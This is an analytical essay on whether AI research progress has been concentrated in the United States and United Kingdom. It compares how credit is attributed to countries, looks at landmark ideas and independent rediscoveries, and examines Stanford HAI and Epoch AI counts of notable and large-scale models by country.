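# Has AI research progress been concentrated in the United States and United Kingdom, and would a shift change its pace?

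## The claim and what it would take to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do work for which people need intelligence, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a program. Most of its recent progress has come from machine learning. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer works through examples and adjusts the weights a little each time so that the program's answers improve. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, includes a system only if it has a learning component and has actually been trained. Training takes compute, which researchers measure as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that the computer carries out. The most capable systems at any given time make up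 the frontier, and they need so much compute that few organisations can pay for the chips and electricity.

People work on AI in many countries, but a common view is that most of the progress has come from the United States and the United Kingdom. Some who hold this view conclude that the pace of AI worldwide depends on those two countries. If they are right, a British funding cut, an American visa rule or a law against very large training runs would slow AI everywhere. Otherwise, these measures would mostly change who does the work.

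### Who makes the claim

The fullest statement of the claim is *The state of AI in different countries*, an overview Lizka Vaintrob wrote in 2023 for an introductory course on AI governance. She was addressing the worry that a country that regulates AI slows itself down and lets a rival take the lead. She wrote that the top laboratories and models were in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that the key research breakthroughs had come largely from the United States and Canada. She argued that if the United States and its allies passed rules that slowed their own developers, China might slow down too, because Chinese advances seemed to rely heavily on research published abroad.

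Even here, the choice of countries shifts from one sentence to the next. For breakthroughs, the United States is paired with Canada rather than Britain. Three scientists shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the work behind modern machine learning, and Vaintrob places all three in Canada and the United States. Britain's position among the top laboratories is also less secure than it looks, because the four leaders she names (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI) are all American companies or subsidiaries of American companies. Britain is included because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and because Britain came second in a count of important models for 2022.

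Vaintrob offers little evidence that China would slow down as well. She quotes an article that compares Chinese developers to a cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. Following the leaders saves effort, but we can't tell how fast Chinese developers would progress alone until the leaders slow down. She also describes a case of plagiarism. In 2021 more than a hundred researchers at Stanford wrote a long paper on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. Half a year later the Beijing Academy of AI released a literature review of similar length on a related subject, and a Google researcher found that large sections were copied from a handful of international papers. But plagiarising a survey doesn't show that researchers are unable to build what it describes. Vaintrob hedges her claim with "might" and "if this is true", and she lists what her overview leaves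 out, including espionage and nearly everything about India and Israel.

Few other sources state the two-country version explicitly. In a 2023 opinion article for The Hill, an American political newspaper, the British prime minister called the two countries "the world's leading democratic AI powers". The word "democratic" excludes China from the comparison, and the phrase describes the countries' standing at the time, not who had produced the progress up to then.

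More recent versions of the claim tend to leave out Britain. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that America "started the AI race". *America First*, an essay from the 2026 debate on slowing AI down, assumes that only one country can produce a frontier model. In *The Two Empires of AI*, the British politician Tom Tugendhat names the United States and China as the two countries with the talent, energy and money that frontier work demands. The US–UK version is therefore mostly a view from around 2023, but it is still worth testing because the same reasoning underlies the claim whichever countries it names.

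### The argument in three steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom produced most of the past progress in AI.
2. Had they not done so, nobody else would have done the same work soon afterwards.
3. Therefore a change in those two countries' capacity for AI research changes the pace of AI in the world.

People who make the claim usually give evidence for the first step and then assert the third. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which can be false even when the first is true.

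Suppose that a team in Boston and a team in Seoul are independently looking for a way to train a model with half the compute. The Boston team publishes a method in March. The Seoul team would have found it in July, but drops its project after reading the paper and builds on the American result. Every later tally credits the United States with the whole invention, because no database records how close the Seoul team came. Without the Boston team, the world would have waited four more months for the method. Those four months are the Boston team's counterfactual contribution, meaning the progress that would have been missing or late without its work.

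If researchers in Seoul had been working on something else, and nobody else would have thought of the method for ten years, the American share would still be 100%, but the loss would be thirty times as large. Counting who published what would not reveal this difference.

A country can also matter more to AI progress than a count of its models would indicate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of statistics on the field, gives the 2025 output of important models for seven countries and territories, and Taiwan is not among them. But according to the same report, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so Taiwan's sudden absence would hurt every laboratory at the frontier.

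A change in "pace" could mean a one-time delay or a lasting slowdown. Suppose researchers in Seoul can make every discovery on their own, but always four months after researchers in Boston. Losing Boston's research would then delay progress by four months once, and progress would continue at its old speed. If the researchers in Seoul instead need each of Boston's results to reach their own next one, progress would slow and the loss would grow every year. The claim that AI "depends on" two countries could mean either, and the two have very different implications for policy.

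### What counts as progress

The first step requires only a count, but it is harder than it looks because people count three different things as progress.

Progress in AI research can mean three things. The first is new ideas, meaning methods that other researchers go on to use. This is probably what most people mean by breakthroughs, and it is the hardest to count because someone has to decide which ideas qualify. The second is frontier systems, the most capable models of their day. A frontier system may contain no new ideas and lead because its owner had a larger budget. The third is the volume of research, measured in papers and patents. These are easy to count, but an unread paper counts as much as a famous one unless the counter adjusts for citations.

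A country can lead on one of these and trail on another. Stanford HAI ranks China first in publications, citations and patent grants, and the United States first in notable models, a term it takes from Epoch AI for models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. If a claim about "most AI progress" doesn't specify ideas, systems or volume, people can choose whichever figure supports their view.

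### Which country gets the credit

The next choice is the attribution rule, which assigns a result to a country. Four are in use, and they assign some of the best-known work in the field to different countries.

The *authors' workplace* rule assigns a breakthrough to the country where its researchers worked. Vaintrob uses it for her list of breakthroughs. She credits Canada with generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, because Ian Goodfellow, an American, was working there when he developed them. The rule suits the question of where research happens, but it is hard to apply to firms with offices abroad. ResNet, an influential design for image recognition, came from Microsoft Research Asia, and Vaintrob lists it under both the United States and China.

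The *firm's headquarters* rule assigns research to the country where the organisation has its seat, regardless of the individual researcher. Epoch AI's database uses a similar rule. It records the country associated with the developing organisation, or "Multinational" if the organisation has ties to several countries.

The *owner's headquarters* rule credits work to the parent company's country, and Britain loses most under it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's offices are still in London, but Tugendhat points out that its talent works under American corporate governance and that American export controls would bind it in a crisis. Britain has five of the 22 breakthroughs of 2022 on Vaintrob's list when they are counted by the laboratory's location, but only one when they are counted by the owner's, because the other four came from DeepMind.

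That switch doesn't change the two countries' combined total, since whatever Britain loses the United States gains. But it matters a good deal for the second and third steps. A British visa rule or a change in British university funding affects people in London, whoever owns the laboratory. An order from the parent company, or an American law that binds it, also affects them.

The last rule counts researchers by *origin*, which might mean their country of birth or of first degree, and it can reverse the picture. According to the *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a proposal for middle-sized AI powers to build frontier models together, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in countries other than the United States and China. Because either tie is enough, the 87 would include a Canadian who has spent a whole career in California. They would also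 include a Briton in London, even though the claim is about the United States and the United Kingdom. The figure is therefore compatible with most of the hundred working in the United States. The proposal uses it to support the hope that other countries could call their leading researchers home.

Published statistics do not always make clear how they assign work to countries. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it is affiliated with an institution based there. Under this wording, a Google employee in London could count as affiliated with an institution based in either Britain or California. The underlying data come from Epoch AI, which assigns countries by organisation, and Stanford HAI's separate ranking of organisations lists DeepMind's research under Google. The count of only one British model for 2025 may therefore reflect how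 models are assigned to countries rather than a collapse in British AI research.

### Joint work

Researchers in different countries often write papers together. Anyone counting papers by country must either give each country on a joint paper one whole credit (full counting) or split one credit among them (fractional counting). Stanford HAI uses a form of full counting for models and warns that some models are counted twice.

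The choice between full and fractional counting matters when a claim combines two countries. Suppose that of ten papers, three have only American authors, one has only British authors, two are joint work by one American and one Briton, and four come from elsewhere. Full counting gives the United States five papers and Britain three, which add up to eight, or 80%, although only six papers had an author in either country. Fractional counting gives the United States four credits and Britain two, which add up to the correct six. Researchers in the two countries share a language and often an employer, so joint papers are likely to be common, and adding full counts will overstate the pair's share.

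Fractional counting also has a weakness, because it treats every author or country on a paper as an equal contributor. If the British partner had the idea and the American partner ran the experiments, an even split doesn't accurately describe either contribution.

### Getting from share to pace

Even if all these choices are made sensibly and the two countries' share comes out high, the second step needs a different kind of evidence, because it concerns something that did not happen. Near-simultaneous discoveries help because they reveal a runner-up who usually goes unrecorded. Natural experiments also help. These are outside events that change one group's circumstances but not another's, such as a war or a purge that drives out one country's scientists. Researchers can then compare what happened in the fields that lost people and the fields that did not.

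A third source is the capability lag, the time between one country's best model reaching a given level and another country's best model reaching it. This lag can be shorter or longer than the delay the world would suffer if the leader vanished. It understates the delay if the follower got there sooner by reading the leader's papers, and overstates it if the follower could have got there sooner by trying but found it cheaper to wait and copy.

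Even if the second step is sound, the third does not follow from it without further assumptions. Past concentration has to persist, and rankings in AI can go out of date within a year or two. The lost capacity also has to disappear rather than move elsewhere. A researcher who leaves Boston because of a visa rule and takes a job in Toronto lowers the American share while doing much the same work. Rivals may also respond to a slower leader by spending more, or by spending less because they feel less pressure to compete.

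The effect also depends on the kind of change. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* lists the considerations that decide whether American rules would slow only America, and it distinguishes between several kinds of rules. Strict limits on large training runs would slow American developers. Incident reporting and clearer legal liability need not slow anyone. Restrictions on publishing research and sharing trained weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones, because foreign developers have been using that research and those weights. This would happen even if the United States kept all its researchers and chips.

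## Where the main ideas in AI were developed

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each connection between units has a weight. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. The ideas behind deep learning and older, logic-based AI came from at least ten countries, with the United States contributing the most. Whether the United States and the United Kingdom together contributed most of these ideas depends on which ideas are counted and who gets credit for them.

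### American and British landmarks

Alan Turing published the best-known early paper on machine intelligence in 1950, while at the University of Manchester. He proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in a written conversation, and suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. A 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire gave artificial intelligence its name and set out a research programme for the field.

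In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, at a Cornell laboratory in Buffalo, published the perceptron, a network that learned from examples to sort patterns. Liu's *Backstory of Backpropagation* describes the machine Rosenblatt built, which took its input from 400 photocells. Rosenblatt wired its first layer at random and trained only the second, because he had no reliable way to train both. In Edinburgh, Donald Michie's group built Freddy, a robot with a camera and a gripper. By 1973, the year of the Lighthill report that led to cuts in British AI research, Freddy could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

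In 1989 Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs in New Jersey trained a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector across a whole image, so it needs far fewer weights. DeepMind, in London, combined deep networks with learning by trial and error, first on Atari video games and then in AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

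Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. It lets each word in a passage draw directly on every other word, so chips can process the whole passage at once. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI in San Francisco published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as the model, its data and its compute grow. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about a tenth. Developers could use these laws to estimate how much a much larger model would reduce the error before paying to train it.

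### Landmarks in other countries

Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Soviet Ukraine, published a method in 1965 for training neural networks with several layers, adding one layer at a time. In Japan in 1967, Shun'ichi Amari trained a multilayer network by adjusting all its weights a little after each example. Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki contained reverse-mode differentiation, an efficient way of calculating how each of many inputs affects a result. He developed it to study rounding errors, and it is now used to train almost every neural network.

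Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel created the programming language Prolog in Marseille in 1972, using ideas that Robert Kowalski had developed in Edinburgh. Prolog let a programmer state facts and rules and leave the computer to derive the consequences. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima built the first deep convolutional network, the Neocognitron, at the Japanese public broadcaster NHK. *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* (Hsiung, 2024) traces the work to NHK's studies of television audiences, which led the broadcaster to open a laboratory for the "bionics of vision" in 1965.

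Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter in Munich and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano published in 1997, allowed networks to retain information over long sequences such as speech. In 2012 a team in Toronto won ImageNet, an image recognition contest, by a wide margin with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on graphics chips. This led many researchers to switch to deep learning. Generative adversarial networks, developed in Montreal in 2014, train two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

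The Chinese landmarks are more recent. In 2015, ResNet, from Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, which made it possible to train networks with more than a hundred layers. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published a way to reduce the memory a transformer needs while generating text. In 2025 it published a method for training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers on problems whose answers can be checked.

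### The share under three rules

The table assigns these eighteen landmarks to countries under three attribution rules, with joint work counted fractionally. Origin is the country where the lead researcher took a first degree, because nationality is hard to establish. For example, Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, lists Ian Goodfellow, the lead author on generative adversarial networks, as Canadian, whereas Vaintrob calls him American. His first degree is from Stanford, so his origin is counted as the United States.

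| Landmark | Authors' workplace | Owner's headquarters | Lead researcher's first degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's paper, 1950 | UK | UK | UK |
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | US | US | US |
| Perceptron, 1958 | US | US | US |
| Ivakhnenko and Lapa's deep networks, 1965 | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | Soviet Union |
| Amari's multilayer training, 1967 | Japan | Japan | Japan |
| Reverse-mode differentiation, 1970 | Finland | Finland | Finland |
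| Prolog, 1972 | France ½, UK ½ | France ½, UK ½ | France ½, US ½ |
| Freddy, 1973 | UK | UK | UK |
| Neocognitron, 1979 | Japan | Japan | Japan |
| Bell Labs' convolutional network, 1989 | US | US | France |
| LSTM, 1997 | Germany ½, Switzerland ½ | Germany ½, Switzerland ½ | Germany |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Canada | Canada | Canada |
| Generative adversarial networks, 2014 | Canada | Canada | US |
| ResNet, 2015 | China | US | China |
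| AlphaGo, 2016 | UK | US | UK |
| Transformer, 2017 | US | US | India |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | US | US | US |
| DeepSeek's reasoning recipe, 2025 | China | China | China |
| **US and UK together** | **8.5 of 18 (47%)** | **9.5 of 18 (53%)** | **7.5 of 18 (42%)** |

The United States and Britain together account for close to half of the landmarks under every counting rule. Their share is just under half by workplace and just over half by owner. The difference is due to ResNet, which was developed outside both countries but at Microsoft, an American company. By workplace, the United States has five landmarks, Britain has three and a half, and Canada, China and Japan have two each. Adding Canada to the American and British total would bring the share to 58%.

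These percentages depend heavily on the choice of entries. Most of the American and British landmarks appear in any standard history, as do AlexNet and ResNet. The table also includes the early work of Ivakhnenko, Amari and Linnainmaa because critics of the standard histories argue that it belongs there. Including it lowers the American and British share.

Each swap of an American or British entry for one from another country, or the reverse, moves the share by almost six percentage points. Replacing those three early entries with John Hopfield's 1982 memory network, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the 1986 American paper that popularized Linnainmaa's method would raise the share by workplace to 64%. Replacing the Dartmouth workshop, Freddy and the scaling laws with three inventions from Munich and Lugano would instead lower it to 31%, and both lists would be defensible.

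The count also gives every landmark the same weight, even though few later systems build on Freddy and almost every leading language model is based on the transformer. Counting the transformer as five entries would raise the share by workplace to 57%.

### The 22 breakthroughs of 2022

The list of 22 breakthroughs that Vaintrob sorted by country avoids some of this arbitrariness. The steering committee of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) chose them for a timeline of the year. Vaintrob credited 13 to the United States, five to the United Kingdom, one to China and three to international collaborations. The United States and United Kingdom therefore account for 18 of the 22, or 82%, and would account for 95% if the collaborations were counted entirely as theirs.

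This share is much higher than the one in the landmark table, partly because the timeline mostly records important releases, which American companies dominated in 2022. Few of the 22 are new methods. They include the launch of ChatGPT, the start of paid subscriptions to GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, and several collections of test tasks. Many of the rest are large models from companies that could afford to train them.

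Vaintrob credits the image generator Stable Diffusion to Britain, and Stability AI, a London company, released it. But Schmidhuber (2022) points out in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that the underlying method, latent diffusion, came from researchers in Munich. Crediting Germany instead would reduce the combined US and UK total to 17.

The committee also chose its entries soon after the events, when publicity counts for more than influence. A similar committee in 1970 would probably have overlooked a Finnish master's thesis. But the 2022 list describes the modern field, where testing new ideas often takes a lot of compute. The older landmarks in the table come from a time when one person with access to a university computer could make a major advance.

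### Who gets left out of the standard history

Short histories of deep learning tend to give similar accounts. A page by the consultancy McKinsey credits Rosenblatt with introducing the perceptron, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT with showing its limits in 1969, and Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams with solving the problem of training multilayer networks in a 1986 paper. It mentions in an aside that some practitioners credit Linnainmaa instead. It also places Hinton at the University of Toronto in 1986, when he was still at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. Indiana University's timeline, *History of deep learning (and some videos)*, goes straight from Minsky and Papert to the same 1986 paper.

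Schmidhuber argues that this story is wrong. Ivakhnenko and Lapa trained multilayer networks four years before Minsky and Papert's book came out, and Amari did so two years before. He writes that research on deep networks was thriving in the 1960s and 1970s, especially outside the English-speaking countries. He blames later authors who republished old methods without citing the originals, sometimes even after learning of them.

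In *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2020) claims that his group at the Technical University of Munich developed many of the ideas behind modern systems in less than twelve months in 1990 and 1991. One was a network that sets the weights of another network, which he regards as an early form of transformer. Another was a pair of competing networks, and he considers Goodfellow's generative adversarial networks a special case of this idea. He also describes ResNet as a version of his team's Highway Network, which came out seven months earlier.

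Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in these claims, but Hsiung, who helps run an oral-history project on Fukushima's laboratory, also makes the case for the Japanese pioneers. Responding to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which went to Hopfield and Hinton, he writes that Amari published an algorithm in 1972 that was mathematically equivalent to the one in Hopfield's 1982 paper. He calls the standard account overwhelmingly North American.

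It can be hard to tell how much an early idea has in common with its famous successor. A 2021 paper co-written by Schmidhuber showed formally that the 1991 Munich method performs the same computation as one simplified kind of transformer, and the newsletter writer akmaier accepts this in *Five Months in Munich*. But the Google team combined a different form of attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, with a training procedure and a layout suited to modern chips. The equivalence therefore supports crediting Munich with part of the mathematics, but not with the whole transformer.

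The main reply to Schmidhuber is that making an idea work is also progress. According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), Hinton said he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation in the 1986 paper. He claimed to have shown clearly that networks could use it to learn interesting internal representations, and he said this made it popular. akmaier makes the same case for the engineers who tested, simplified and enlarged later designs. Schmidhuber accepts that popularisers deserve credit for popularising a method, as long as they aren't also credited with inventing it.

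Both sides can therefore be right about credit, but their positions have different implications for the pace of AI. Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish and never published it, and Liu found almost no citations of it before the 2010s. AI would probably have developed at much the same speed without it. Yet the thesis is good evidence that someone outside the United States and Britain could find the method. Neglected foreign work adds little to a country's share of past progress, but it weakens the claim that only researchers in those two countries could have made the same discoveries.

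### What independent rediscoveries reveal

The time between two independent discoveries of the same idea gives a rough estimate of how much later the idea would have come without the first discoverer. The best-documented case in AI is backpropagation, which a 1986 paper made famous.

To improve a network, a computer needs to calculate how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. Backpropagation does this for every weight in one backward pass, starting from the error and working back through the layers. If a layer's output x feeds into the next layer's output y, and the error E depends on y, the chain rule of calculus gives dE/dx = dE/dy × dy/dx. The computer already has dE/dy from the previous step, so it doesn't have to calculate it again. A simpler but slower method is to nudge one weight, run the network again, and repeat for every other weight. Liu mentions NETtalk, a network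 from the 1980s with 18,629 weights, for which this method would have taken 18,629 extra runs for every round of adjustments.

Several people developed backpropagation separately. Engineers working on control problems had precursors of it in the early 1960s, and Linnainmaa had the general version in 1970. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, developed it around 1971, but his thesis committee first doubted that it would work and later called it too simple for a doctorate. He did not manage to publish it for neural networks until the early 1980s. Rumelhart rediscovered it in San Diego in 1982. *Who invented backpropagation?*, an online post, adds related work from the Soviet Union in 1971 and two papers from 1985, one by LeCun, then a student in Paris.

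Backpropagation would have arrived with little or no delay even if every American had missed it. Linnainmaa had the calculation in 1970, and LeCun published a related procedure for neural networks a year before the famous American paper.

Its acceptance might have taken much longer, because publication alone had not been enough before. According to Schmidhuber, Amari's networks were learning useful internal representations about two decades before Rumelhart's. In an interview that Liu quotes, Rumelhart accepted that Amari had probably made the discovery independently but said Amari hadn't done anything with it.

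The rediscoveries clustered in the 1980s, which suggests that cheaper computers mattered more than any one inventor. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. Marcian Hoff contributed to this drop by helping to invent the microprocessor at Intel, after he had tried and failed to train a two-layer network at Stanford.

But cheap computers don't explain why so many capable people missed backpropagation for so long. Rosenblatt, Hoff and Hoff's supervisor Bernard Widrow all wanted a way to train more than one layer. Liu suspects the main reason was bad luck, along with a shared belief that an artificial neuron had to be either on or off, when backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. When Werbos proposed such units, Minsky turned him away because biologists held that neurons were all-or-nothing. The leading American groups shared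 this assumption, while Amari in Japan was already using gradient methods. Concentrating research in a few places may therefore delay some discoveries, because people who work closely together can overlook the same thing.

Other cases give a wide range of gaps:

| Idea | Earlier work | Later work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that recalls a whole pattern from a damaged one | Amari, Japan, 1972 | Hopfield, US, 1982 | 10 years |
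| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | Waibel, Japan, 1987 (speech) | LeCun, US, 1989 (images) | 2 years |
| Contest-winning deep convolutional network on graphics chips | DanNet, Switzerland, May 2011 | AlexNet, Canada, September 2012 | 16 months |
| Networks with a hundred or more layers | Highway Network, Switzerland, May 2015 | ResNet, China, December 2015 | 7 months |
| Language models trained by reinforcement to reason at length | OpenAI, US, September 2024 | DeepSeek, China, January 2025 | 4 months |

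Only the Amari–Hopfield pair is clearly a case of independent discovery. In the other pairs, the later team could have read the earlier work, except that OpenAI kept its training method secret, so DeepSeek could at least have known that the approach worked. The gaps get shorter down the table, perhaps because the field is larger and researchers communicate faster, but this doesn't mean that a team working in isolation would now need only months.

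The earlier team was outside the United States and Britain in every case except the last, so these examples are better evidence that other countries can originate ideas than that they can quickly replace American ones. The transformer would be the most useful test, but no second team discovered it independently, because researchers everywhere could read the Google paper and had no reason to keep looking. Researchers in Montreal had already published an attention mechanism for translation in 2014, so another team is unlikely to have needed decades to find the transformer, but nobody knows whether it would have taken one year or five.

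The scaling laws have a clearer precedent. In 2017, researchers at Baidu's laboratory in California reported that error falls predictably as data grows, so an earlier version of the finding would have existed without OpenAI's paper. This precedent also counts as American under the workplace rule, and counts as Chinese only under the owner's rule.

Ideas developed outside the United States also relied on American resources. AlexNet, a Canadian system, was trained on ImageNet photographs that an American university team had assembled, and it ran on graphics chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. Its Swiss predecessor also ran on graphics chips. Without the chips, researchers in Toronto and Lugano might have had the same ideas but been unable to show that they worked.

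Fukushima's career shows how an idea can begin in one country and develop in another. He saw the Neocognitron as a way to study the brain and, according to Hsiung, had little interest in enlarging it with bigger data sets. NHK increasingly wanted practical applications, and he resigned in 1988. LeCun's group at Bell Labs published its zip-code reader the next year.

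## Important models and computing power by country

A database of AI models is less arbitrary than a list of landmarks because it has published entry criteria and many more entries. The best-known count by country appears in Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, which draws on Epoch AI's database. In the 2025 count, the United States and Britain together have a little over half of the world's notable models, all but one of them American. Britain's share depends mostly on how the counters classify DeepMind. China ranks ahead of the United States on lists with other entry criteria.

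### How a model gets on the list

According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that documents the database, a trained model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- It cost more than $1 million to train (in 2023 dollars), or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- More than a million people use it each month.
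- It was the best of its time at a task of genuine interest.
- It has comparable historical significance.
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be at least as notable as models that meet the other conditions.

The evidence that a model was the best of its time is usually a record on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Staff can also accept other evidence. They count GraphCast, a weather model, because its developers compared it with rival forecasts on a weather database.

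New models rarely have 5,000 citations, so most must qualify through cost, users or performance, which favours companies. If the most expensive model so far had cost $500 million, any model that cost over $5 million would qualify, even a mediocre one. A university team with $50,000 would need to set a performance record or get a favourable staff decision. In 2025, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models, and universities alone produced one.

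The list also measures systems better than ideas. Epoch AI says, for example, that a study of scaling laws in board games doesn't qualify because it used small models, had few citations and didn't try to set a record. But scaling laws were among the ideas that made today's large models possible.

Stanford HAI then applies its one-author rule, so a joint American and British model adds one to each country's total.

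### The counts from 2022 to 2025

The table gives the figures as Stanford HAI first published them.

| Year of release | Edition of the AI Index | United States | China | United Kingdom | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2023 | 16 | 3 | 8 | several with one or two |
| 2024 | 2025 | 40 | 15 | 0 | France 3, several with one |
| 2025 | 2026 | 50 | 30 | 1 | South Korea 5; Canada, France and Hong Kong 1 each |

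The figure of zero British models for 2024 is an inference. *Which country is winning the race to be the world's AI leader?* (Davies, 2025) reports three models for all of Europe, and *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024* (Bett, 2025) reports three for France. That leaves none for Britain if "Europe" includes it, as it appears to in the 2026 edition.

The United States and Britain account for 51 of the 95 models for 2025, or 54%. If the one British model also had an American author, it was counted twice, and the two countries have 50 different models, or 53%.

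The American and British majority is small enough that eight more notable models from other countries would end it. OpenAI released 19 of the 95 models. If it had released 11, the American and British share would have been 49%. Four companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI) account for 43 of the models, so the national total partly reflects how often a few firms choose to release models.

The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. American output appears to rise from 40 models to 50, and Chinese output to double, but Stanford HAI describes 2025 as a year of decline in all major areas. For that to be true, the 2024 figures must have grown to more than 50 for the United States and more than 30 for China by 12 February 2026, when Stanford HAI copied the database for its 2026 edition.

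That revision raises China's count relative to the American one. China's 2024 count went from 15 to at least 31, so the first count missed more than half of the Chinese models that now qualify. The 2026 edition's chart shows 98 notable models in total for 2024. At least 31 of those were Chinese, so at most about 67 were American, and the first count missed no more than about 40% of the American ones. Epoch AI says it adds the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add others. If the 2025 figures follow the same pattern, China's share for that year will also rise.

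Some sources also give figures of 59 American and 35 Chinese notable models for 2025. These don't match Stanford HAI's report and may come from a later version of the database. By either count, the United States has about 1.7 notable models for each Chinese one.

The 2022 figures are even harder to compare with later ones. In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI used an older definition of a "significant" system and counted 32 from industry and three from academia for 2022. The chart in the 2026 edition has 91 models for that year. Epoch AI's own pages also differ on the criteria, with one description of the database setting the citation requirement at 1,000 rather than 5,000. For 2023, Fudan University gives 61 American and 15 Chinese models. The first-published figures, taken in sequence, show American output jumping from 16 to 61, falling to 40 and recovering to 50, but much of that movement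 comes from changes in the counting.

### How DeepMind changes Britain's share

Britain's count of important models fell from eight in 2022 to none in 2024, then rose to one in 2025. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California, to form Google DeepMind. Its main models, the Gemini series, come from teams on both sides of the Atlantic. Someone counting models by country who used to credit DeepMind's work to London now has good reason to credit it to California, and this change probably explains much of Britain's apparent decline.

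Google had 12 notable models in 2025, including DeepMind's. If each had an author in London and Stanford HAI also credited Britain for all of them, Britain's count would rise from one to 13 and its share from 1% to 14%, well ahead of South Korea's. This is the upper limit, since some of the 12 may have had no British author. The combined American and British total would stay at 51, because Google's models already count as American.

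A 2019 analysis of benchmark results had the same problem. The analyst used a database of progress on AI benchmarks from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. He took the papers behind the five best algorithms on each benchmark and removed duplicates. American institutions had contributed to 91 of the papers, European institutions to 17, and Canadian and Chinese institutions to 14 each.

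But the analysis counted DeepMind's papers among the 91 American ones and all other British papers among the 17 European ones. This matters little for the two-country claim, because the United States and DeepMind together had about two thirds of the credits awarded to these four groups. However, the analysis is nearly useless for a claim about Britain, because it counts the country's leading laboratory separately from its universities.

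These results are good evidence that the United States led in the late 2010s. The analysis selected papers by test scores, which left less room for personal judgement than Epoch AI's staff have, although someone still had to choose the benchmarks. The results are a poor guide to the present, because China was level with Canada in that analysis and now has 30 notable models to Canada's one.

### Models above a fixed amount of compute

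Another way to reduce the role of judgement is to count every model above a threshold of training compute, which Epoch AI sets at 10^23 FLOP. Training such a model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*.

According to Epoch AI's written summary, developers in the United States made over half of these large-scale models and developers in China made a quarter. The summary gives totals of 45 for the European Union and 42 for the United Kingdom. The UK's total, close to that of the whole EU, suggests a much stronger position than its single notable model for 2025 does.

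The data plotted beneath that summary give another picture. They appear to be running totals stacked on top of one another, and subtracting each layer from the next gives these counts up to September 2025:

| Country or category | Large-scale models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 169 | 37% |
| United States | 151 | 33% |
| Multinational | 63 | 14% |
| Other countries | 61 | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 2% |

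On these figures, the United States and Britain together account for 35%. Counting every multinational model as at least partly theirs would raise that to only 49%.

Epoch AI's summary may describe an older version of the data, or it may assign models to countries differently. The chart lists a model whose developers come from different countries as "Multinational" and counts it for none of them. Our World in Data uses the same data but credits such a model to every country involved. If Epoch AI's summary did the same, joint work between Britain and the United States could account for much of the difference between 42 British models and nine.

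A more recent count also puts China first. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, finds from Epoch AI's data that Chinese organisations released 79 (48%) of 164 "frontier" models in 2025, while American organisations released 68 (41%). The paper uses "frontier" more loosely than usual, since many of the 164 models released that year can't have been among the most capable of their day.

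The same paper measures how concentrated model development is by squaring each country's percentage share and adding the results. The index would be 10,000 if one country made every model. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released up to July. When calculated by firm, the index was only around 490 in 2025. Model development has therefore become more concentrated in a few countries while remaining spread across many companies. However, the two countries whose shares are growing are the United States and China.

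China does better on these lists partly because a fixed threshold becomes easier to pass over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate it grows more than a thousandfold in five years, so a model trained with just over 10^23 FLOP was near the frontier in 2020 but far behind it by 2025. The count now measures how many organisations can train a fairly large model, and China has many of them.

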